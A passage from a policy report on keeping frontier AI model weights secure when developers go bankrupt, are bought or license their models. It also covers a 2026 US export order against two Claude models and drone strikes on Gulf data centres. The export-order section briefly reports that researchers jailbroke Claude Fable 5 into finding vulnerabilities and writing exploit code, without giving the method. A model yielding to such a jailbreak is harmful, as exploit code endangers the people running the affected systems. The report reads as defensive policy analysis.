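If a refusal lowered the price, a creditor with a claim on the weights might argue that the government had taken its property without compensation. A dissenting appeals judge raised this problem in the Quanta case over sites that were a burden to the estate, and it would be more serious for weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. There is also a gap in the law. The NRC can refuse consent because possessing the material without a licence is illegal, but no such law covers model weights. Until Congress passes one, the nearest substitute is a bankruptcy judge who sets security conditions for bidders.

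A developer could pay in advance for someone to guard its weights after it fails. This should cost far less than cleaning up Moab. Ten security and technical staff at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, less than three weeks of Character.AI's losses before its bankruptcy. Storing a few encrypted terabytes offline would add very little to that.

Model weights also need to be secured for less time than radioactive material. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, whereas open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about six months. Two years of funding to secure the weights would often be enough.

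The fund matters most when no acceptable buyer exists or a government has blocked the sale, because creditors then have little reason to pay for guards. It would not pay for the harm if the weights leaked, and no amount of money could recover the copies.

A trustee is unlikely to abandon weights that somebody wants to buy. The greater danger is a copy the trustee doesn't know about. An old checkpoint in a cloud account that nobody pays for anymore, for example, could be left behind much like the radiotherapy machine in Goiânia. A ban on abandonment does little about such copies unless the trustee also has a duty to search for them.

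Midlantic may not do much to protect known copies of the weights, because it applies only when abandoning them would break a law that protects the public. A state AI law that makes developers follow their own published security plans might qualify if it still binds the trustee. The dissenters' dynamite exception might suit weights better because it depends on there being an emergency, and a trustee with the only working passwords may be the only person who can prevent a theft.

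Quanta's trustee faced a clean-up that could have used up the estate, but a trustee with unsaleable weights can have them erased for very little. An order to delete the weights is also less likely to become a debt under Kovacs, because a developer that still controls its servers can obey it without paying a contractor. An order to track down stolen copies could still become a debt, because the developer might be able to comply only by spending money.

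### Wind-down plans for AI developers

A developer could combine these rules in a plan written before it gets into trouble. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to file "living wills", which are plans for their own orderly failure. Nothing as detailed seems to exist for AI developers. A useful plan would include an up-to-date inventory of weights and keys, a custodian that has agreed to take them, money in a trust, and bonuses for security staff who stay. It would also specify when the custodian should erase the weights instead of waiting for a buyer.

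One objection is that the inventory would show thieves where to find the weights. The developer could keep the full version offline and give the agency only a summary, but someone has to be able to find it after the staff have left. Plans also go out of date, and the NRC's three-year interval would be far too long for a company that saves new checkpoints every day. Atlas's bond shows the risk of keeping a sum fixed while regulators consider a new plan.

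Bankruptcy law generally overrides contract terms that take a company's property because it has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. A contract that moved the weights to a custodian on the day of the filing might therefore fail. A transfer triggered by a security lapse, such as alarms going unanswered for 24 hours, might have a better chance, but creditors could still challenge it, so a federal law would be safer than a contract.

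Small developers would object to the cost, with some reason. A threshold based on a model's capabilities could exempt most of them, though a small company that holds a licensed copy of a frontier model would still need a plan. If no agency could demand a plan, the pressure would have to come from lenders, insurers and cloud companies, which could require one in their contracts. Lenders would be the least reliable because they would usually rather see the weights sold than erased.

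## Acquisitions and licence deals that move or copy a model

A developer running short of money can look for a richer partner before it goes bankrupt. A partner that buys the whole company can in principle end up with every copy of the weights. In 2024, large technology companies often chose instead to license a start-up's models and hire its leading researchers. The start-up then stayed in business and kept its own copy, so this kind of deal can increase the number of organisations holding the weights.

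### Google and Character.AI

On August 2, 2024, Character.AI gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its "current LLM [large language model] technology", according to the announcement quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google. In *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*, Durán put the price at US$2.7 billion (the headline figure is in Australian dollars) and reported that 20 percent of staff left.

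Under a non-exclusive licence, Character.AI could keep using its technology and license it to others. It still had weights two years later, because the bankruptcy schedule that Rijo described lists all its AI models. The schedule does not show whether these include the 2024 models.

It is also uncertain whether Google received the weight files, because neither company has published the contract. But $2.7 billion would be a lot to pay for a model licence that didn't include the weights, even if much of the money was for hiring Shazeer. Google had also been supplying Character.AI with cloud computing since 2023, so some of the files may already have been on Google's machines.

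Dominic Perella, Character.AI's interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that the deal gave the company enough money for another 18 months. Perella said that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", and the company largely stopped training them. It filed for bankruptcy 26 months after the deal. Google's money therefore postponed the problem of who would look after Character.AI's models, but only until the 2026 auction.

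A full purchase might have avoided this. The two companies considered one but concluded that regulators were unlikely to allow it, according to OODA Loop (2024). Competition regulators had reason to worry about Google buying a rival, but blocking such purchases also leaves the weaker company with its copy of the model.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, lost far more of its staff in March 2024, when Microsoft hired almost all of the company's roughly 70 employees, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The best public account is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

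Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to all of Inflection's existing intellectual property for developing models and chatbots. The regulator blacked out the detailed list in its decision, so the decision does not confirm that the licence included weights. Inflection also agreed not to sue over the hiring, and Microsoft increased its credit line.

Microsoft told the regulator that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. Inflection soon announced that it would offer its latest model, Inflection 2.5, through licensing partnerships and on Microsoft's cloud. Each partner that received the model's files would have become another custodian of them.

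Under a further agreement, Microsoft lent Inflection a team of Inflection's former employees to provide engineering support for a transition period. Other deals should copy this arrangement, but it also shows that Inflection's new staff could not yet run everything themselves. They presumably knew less than the former employees about where old checkpoints and passwords were.

The regulator decided that the deal counted as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection, because a team and its know-how can amount to a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users. It was assessing competition, so it had no reason to examine whether Inflection could still protect a model it had licensed to Microsoft.

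### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought all of xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. xAI became a subsidiary, so the same legal entity still owned the weights, and the deal did not require copying them to a new data centre.

This was an unusually easy case because Elon Musk controlled both companies. It was also partly a rescue, since the press had reported in 2025 that xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in. Even so, two more of xAI's twelve founders announced their departures within two weeks, bringing the total to six.

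| Deal | Weights before | Weights after | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google–Character.AI, 2024 | Character.AI | Character.AI and probably Google | Founders and about 20% of staff |
| Microsoft–Inflection, 2024 | Inflection | Inflection and probably Microsoft | Almost everyone |
| SpaceX–xAI, 2026 | xAI | xAI, now owned by SpaceX | Two more founders within two weeks |

The table leaves out cloud companies, which may hold copies too.

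In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies, including Microsoft, made public safety promises to the White House, including one to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Inflection was still responsible for its promises after most of the people who would have carried them out moved to Microsoft.

In May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, under which developers promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025. In 2025 the evaluator METR listed twelve companies that had published frameworks, and Inflection was not among them. Its absence matters less if it had stopped training frontier models by then, though it could still have had old weights to protect.

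Character.AI had signed neither set of commitments. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework in 2025, and California law requires it to keep one under its new owner.

### When a purchase is a rescue

When a developer is about to fail, a sale to a solvent buyer is usually best for security, because the buyer can keep paying the staff and the hosting bills and leave the weights where they are.

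How much a deal helps depends mostly on the copy at the weaker company. Suppose that a struggling developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and a strong buyer has a 1 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the two risks as independent:

- No deal: 10 percent
- Licence, with both companies holding a copy: 1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9 percent
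- Full purchase, with the old copies destroyed: 1 percent

The licence adds only a little risk, but it gives up nearly all the benefit of a strong owner. If the seller spends some of the fee on security and halves its own risk to 5 percent, the total falls to about 6 percent, so a licence can still be better than no deal.

The full purchase gets down to 1 percent only if somebody finds the old copies. Tracing years of backups could take months, and a buyer in a hurry to launch a product may not bother. The seller may also need its systems to serve customers during the move, in which case two sets of files exist and engineers at both companies need access.

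The buyer may also inherit an undetected breach in the seller's network. Hackers broke into the Starwood hotel group's reservation system in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016, kept the old system running, and did not discover the breach until 2018. The hackers had reached more than 300 million guest records. A buyer of frontier weights should check the seller's network for intruders before connecting it to its own.

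None of this helps if the buyer protects its systems less well than the seller did, as could easily happen in a bankruptcy auction.

### Old licences and new liabilities

Buying every asset of a failed developer does not necessarily make the buyer the only custodian of its model, because earlier licences can survive the sale. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets a licensee keep its rights if a bankrupt developer tries to drop the licence, and a sale of the company's assets does not remove those rights. Google can probably keep using whatever it licensed from Character.AI in 2024, whoever ends up owning the company.

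A bankrupt licensee generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the developer's consent, which would let the developer stop its model from going to an unknown buyer. But weights are mostly protected, if at all, as trade secrets, and it is less clear that the same rule applies to trade-secret licences.

Trade secret protection depends on taking reasonable steps to keep the secret. Baker Donelson points out that a distressed company that has cut its security budget may struggle to prove it took those steps. This gives creditors a financial reason to keep paying for security, because poorly guarded weights could lose legal protection as well as leak.

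A "free and clear" sale protects the buyer mainly from claims over what the seller did. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* (2026) warns that such a sale does not protect the buyer from claims over its own use of a model trained on unlicensed material. Licences for the training data may also end when the developer becomes insolvent, and courts have not decided whether anyone can lawfully use the finished model after they end.

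A licensee can face lawsuits over the seller's product. Families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides, also sued Google, the licensee, and both companies agreed to settle (Fortune, 2026). The settlements leave open whether a court would have held Google responsible.

### Who counts as the developer after a sale

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights.

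This works fairly well when someone buys the whole company. The company that trained the model still exists, and its new parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million, so a small developer bought by a large one can come under the stricter rules. The new owner can weaken the framework, but has to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

California's law works badly when someone buys only the model files, as in a Section 363 bankruptcy sale. The buyer has not trained anything, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer. The seller still is, but by then it may be an empty shell. A court might treat the buyer as a frontier developer anyway, especially if it trains the model further, but California should close the gap before a large developer fails.

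Under New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, a company that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the responsible developer, as long as the seller kept none of those rights. In a deal like Google's, where the seller kept its rights, the seller would have remained responsible. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to align much of it with California's law. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and a buyer should check the amended text before relying on the transfer clause.

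The EU's AI Act assigns its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about what Inflection said it had used for Inflection-2. These duties include cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

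Someone who buys the provider acquires a company that already has these duties. A buyer of the files alone did not develop the model, but regulators would probably treat it as the provider if it sold the model in Europe under its own name. Under European Commission guidance, a company also becomes the provider of a modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A buyer that only stores the weights, or uses them only outside Europe, may owe nothing under the act, even though the weights are just as easy to steal.

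### Foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, separately reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business. It can also review some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology, such as those that would let the investor see secret technical information. A 2018 law made clear that its reviews can cover bankruptcy sales.

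CFIUS can negotiate security conditions, but only the president can block a deal or order a buyer to sell. The president can also act after closing if the parties never obtained clearance. The Chinese company Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without seeking a review, then sold it in 2020 under pressure from CFIUS. A forced sale four years later would be nearly useless for model weights, because the buyer could keep a copy abroad where no US official could look for it. CFIUS therefore has to review such a deal before anyone hands over the weights.

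A foreign company can buy a government-funded technology developer out of bankruptcy, as happened with A123 Systems. A123, a US battery maker with a federal grant of up to $249 million, filed for Chapter 11 in October 2012. The US arm of Wanxiang, a Chinese car parts group, won the auction that December with a bid of about $257 million. A123's military contracts went to an American company, Navitas Systems, for $2.25 million. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale within days, but Wanxiang also needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). It received that clearance in late January 2013, about seven weeks after the auction.

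A frontier developer might not have enough cash to last seven more weeks, so its lenders would have to budget for the review. The harder problem is that a frontier model's dangerous abilities are in the same file as its useful ones, so the developer could not separate them as A123 could separate its military work. CFIUS would probably have to choose between blocking the sale and accepting conditions on how the buyer stores and uses the whole model.

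CFIUS may have no role if a foreign company merely licenses a model and hires some of the researchers, because that might not amount to control of a US business. The government would then have to rely on export controls to stop the weights leaving the country.

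## The US order against two Claude models in June 2026

US export controls mostly apply to goods such as chips and machine tools, but they can also cover technical information. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them against two of Anthropic's Claude models, and the company shut both down the same night. Anthropic was solvent and fully staffed, so nobody needed to rescue its weights, but the US government might use the same power if a frontier developer failed.

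### From the letter to the restoration

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

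An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

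Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to every destination and every "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, and any company not set up in the United States. The export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

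Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all of them, including Americans. It announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies without a licence. The letter also cleared foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

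By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls and, as Spencer Fane points out, did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal if he did.

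### How an is-informed letter works

The June 12 letter was an "is-informed letter", which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

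Commerce can issue an is-informed letter quickly because it can skip the usual steps. A new regulation normally needs a public draft and a comment period. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that this letter had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

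Commerce does not publish these letters, which it had used fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The text of Lutnick's letter became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Secrecy can help the government avoid alerting attackers to a weakness. It would be awkward in a bankruptcy, because bidders can't price the weights properly without knowing about the licence requirement.

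A company that receives a letter has few legal grounds to challenge it. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the law that people use to challenge federal agencies, so a company mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026), but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending.

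### Was it lawful, and was it needed?

The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Claude. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the order's legal basis at least plausible. He called weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, since they only send a prompt to a server and get an answer back.

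Commerce had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power. The order's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries.

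Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein raises a different argument for the government, that some of the model's answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That argument would better support blocking those answers than banning every foreign user.

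These objections are much weaker for the weights themselves. Even the Harvard essay, which doubts the order's legality, accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce would therefore be on firmer legal ground than it was in June if it used an is-informed letter to keep a failed developer's weights from foreigners.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

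Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

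Anthropic has the better case on the public record, though the government may have had information it could not disclose. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had compared, while the government published no evidence.

Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In February and March the administration had declared the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge called the government's record for those actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), although a federal appeals court later upheld a parallel designation. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set clear standards and a fair process first.

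### The copies that stayed where they were

The published terms did not require Anthropic to do anything about stored copies of the weights, such as counting them, erasing them or improving their security. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the acts that needed a licence: taking a model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, retransferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Anthropic restored Fable one day after the controls ended, so it had evidently kept the weights.

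Cutting off access stops customers from using a model, but a thief who had copied the weights on June 11 could have run them throughout the shutdown. The order also depended on Anthropic having engineers who were available on a Friday evening and willing to carry it out. A developer whose staff had already left might have no one to read the letter.

The licence requirement could hinder a rescue. If Anthropic had kept a copy in a foreign data centre that came under attack, it could have brought the files back to the United States, but sending them to a safer country nearby would have been a re-export and so required a licence. Encryption might have helped, because the regulations generally don't treat sending unclassified technology with end-to-end encryption as an export, provided foreigners don't get the keys and the files don't go to certain countries, including China and Russia.

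Another gap is that the export rules mostly exclude published software, so a letter might not stop an owner from publishing the weights online.

### A letter to a bankrupt developer

In a bankruptcy, Commerce could use such a letter to block, within hours, a transfer of weights to a foreign company, even after a judge had approved the sale. The buyer could apply for a licence, but a 1995 executive order gives the agencies up to 90 days to resolve an application, which is longer than the 80 days Character.AI planned for its whole bankruptcy.

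A foreign investor could get around part of this by setting up a US company to make the purchase. That company would not be a "foreign person", so it could receive the weights in the United States, but it could not lawfully send them to its owner abroad. It would be up to CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, to stop the purchase itself.

In Chapter 11 the company that received the letter still exists and usually still runs itself, so the letter still applies. In Chapter 7 a trustee takes over the property and might argue that nobody had informed the trustee of the letter's requirements. Commerce could end that argument by sending the trustee a letter the same day, which the police-power exception to the freeze on creditors should allow.

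Cloud companies are a harder case because Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic. A separate export rule forbids anyone from storing, moving or servicing a controlled item if they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A cloud company that had read about the order therefore could not safely help ship the weights abroad. To be sure of covering every custodian, Commerce would have to write to each one, and it has no list of them.

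The order's effect on foreign staff could do the most damage. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic could rely on its many other employees for the two weeks until Lutnick cleared its foreign staff. A bankrupt developer might already have lost half its security team, and a similar order could remove several more people in an evening.

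Foreign employees could probably continue some of their work. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, so a foreign engineer could likely keep patching servers that hold encrypted weights. Decrypting a copy to check it would be riskier. A simple solution is to exempt the developer's existing foreign employees, as Lutnick's second letter did. In a bankruptcy, Commerce should include that exemption in the first letter.

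### Compelling, seizing or buying

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put orders needed for national defence ahead of other work. The government could use the act to make a cloud company keep storing a failed developer's weights, as long as it paid the company's normal price. Obtaining the weights this way would be harder, because the act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't normally supply, and a developer that sells only access could argue that it doesn't normally supply weights.

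In February 2026, Amodei said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic remove safeguards from Claude. The Pentagon chose the supply chain designation instead, so the courts did not rule on whether the act could be used that way.

The act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights and who owned and possessed them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Commerce lacks a list of custodians, and a similar rule today would provide much of it.

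Outright seizure needs clearer authority. The 1950 act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government must also pay fair compensation for property it takes. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this property can include trade secrets, so the requirement would probably cover weights. Federal agents with a warrant can take servers quickly, but they need evidence of a crime, which bankruptcy alone does not provide.

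If the weights are already up for auction, it may be simplest for the government to buy them. An agency with enough money could outbid other bidders and then store or erase the weights, and creditors would have little reason to object.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The US government already has some experience holding a frontier model. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. That May, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

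Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, by August 28. Los Alamos shares the machine with two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The laboratory's announcement does not describe the delivery, and the details about briefcases and guards come from Vox's reporting.

Los Alamos would be a sensible place to put a failed developer's weights. It has guards, staff with security clearances and computers cut off from the internet. Its Venado supercomputer, with 2,560 combined processor and AI chips, could easily run the model. Storing the weights without running them would take only a few encrypted drives in a vault.

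But this was a planned delivery by a healthy company that wanted it to work, and it still took about four months from the announcement. It also increased the number of copies, since OpenAI kept its own. In a collapse, officials would have only days to find the files and keys, perhaps without help from the people who made them. They would then have to get every other custodian to erase its copy.

The government may end up holding the weights of more models. A June 2026 presidential memorandum says no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Keeping the weights on government machines is one way to achieve that. If the developer then failed, the government would still have a working model, but it would need to hire some of the developer's engineers to maintain it.

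## Data centres attacked in the Gulf in 2026

Los Alamos is a guarded site in a stable country, but AI companies also run models in data centres abroad, where they rely on a foreign government to keep attackers away. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. The next day, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain.

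Neither the UAE nor Bahrain collapsed or lost control of its territory, and as of early December nobody had reported the loss or theft of model weights in the attacks. The strikes are good evidence of how exposed data centres are and how quickly customers can leave them, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a hostile group took one over.

### Confirmed strikes and Iranian claims

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones" that can take over from one another. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that the zones in a region are in separate places but within 100 kilometres of each other. This arrangement protects well against a fire or a power cut, which rarely affects two zones at once.

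At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck one of the three zones in AWS's UAE region and started a fire, according to an AWS update quoted in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026). About 18 hours later, AWS reported a power problem in a second zone. Confirmation that drones had hit two UAE sites and damaged one in Bahrain came nearly 36 hours after the first report of trouble, The Stack noted. The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

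Around 60 AWS services in the region failed at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The outages affected banks, payment systems and delivery apps. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that the standard recovery plans failed because two of the three zones were lost at once. AWS leaves customers to arrange their own backups further away.

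Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) has claimed more than anyone else has confirmed. In early April it announced that it had destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain. UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed only a fire at a company's facility. However, AWS did lose a second Bahrain zone that month, which took its whole Bahrain region offline.

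The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai's media office denied, according to China Daily (2026). Atalan reports in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that shrapnel from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building, and the IRGC may have been referring to this damage.

On July 21, after fighting had resumed, the IRGC said that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported that Amazon and the two governments had not responded at the time. The region was already offline, so the lack of a new outage is little evidence for or against the claim.

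### How customers moved, and what AWS could not recover

In the first days, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most eventually did so by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Some Gulf companies looked for data centre capacity in India, where operators received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks.

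On April 30, AWS said that restoring its UAE region would take several months, and 37 services there were still disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On September 15, it announced that it could not recover any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones and that AWS planned its next Bahrain update for early 2027.

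A developer with a master copy at home would not have lost its model in these attacks. It would have lost only material that existed nowhere else, such as recent checkpoints from a training run at the damaged site.

Data that AWS cannot restore may still be readable. A drive from a wet, broken building may still work when plugged in elsewhere, so AWS or the local authorities need to guard the wreckage until all the drives are accounted for. This is fairly easy to arrange in a functioning state.

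### Frontier models in the UAE

No public list shows which models ran in the damaged buildings. The US military runs Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, but *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) found no public information on whether the strikes affected any military computing.

Frontier weights were probably already in the UAE. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using advanced chips there to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which requires having the weights on site.

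Much more data centre capacity was planned in the Gulf. In May 2025, the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is building it with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

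The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 100,000 chips.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video, with a map, naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the campus by September.

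### US security terms

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to advanced chips. When the two governments announced the campus, they promised identity checks on customers and reserved the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved providers. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms.

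The public terms are mainly meant to keep China from getting or using the chips. They do not appear to require anyone to move or erase weights if the UAE loses control of a site.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that dealt with weights more directly. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply. Commerce can still send an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic, or add conditions to chip licences. A sensible condition would require the developer to keep the encryption keys outside the host state and practise locking the weights from abroad.

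### Is the Gulf too exposed?

Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran failed to frighten investors away. The Gulf still has money, cheap energy and a location close to customers in South Asia and East Africa. By May 6, its defences had stopped about 93 percent of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its 5,208 drones.

Soliman wrote before the July fighting and before AWS admitted the permanent losses, but some later events support Soliman's argument. In late August, AWS still expected to open its first Saudi region in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reported new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi in November.

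The interception figures are less reassuring for any one building, because 403 missiles and drones still got through. Two direct hits and a near miss were enough to disable most of one AWS region and damage another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out that destroying some of the cooling equipment can shut down a whole site, even if the servers aren't hit.

The UAE seems to take this seriously. Reuters' sources expected it to spread most of the campus over several locations, add air defences and put some facilities underground, although G42 said work was going as planned.

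Soliman is probably right that the Gulf will keep building data centres, but continued investment offers little reassurance to a developer deciding where to store weights. Spreading the campus out makes it harder to destroy but gives the UAE more buildings to guard.

The usual advice for protecting data, which is to keep copies in other regions, has a similar drawback. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports that an underground bunker costs about twice as much as an ordinary data centre, and quotes a security researcher who considers copies in other regions the cheapest protection. This advice suits a bank very well, but a developer that already has safe copies at home only gives thieves another target by adding more.

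### Ukraine's evacuation in 2022

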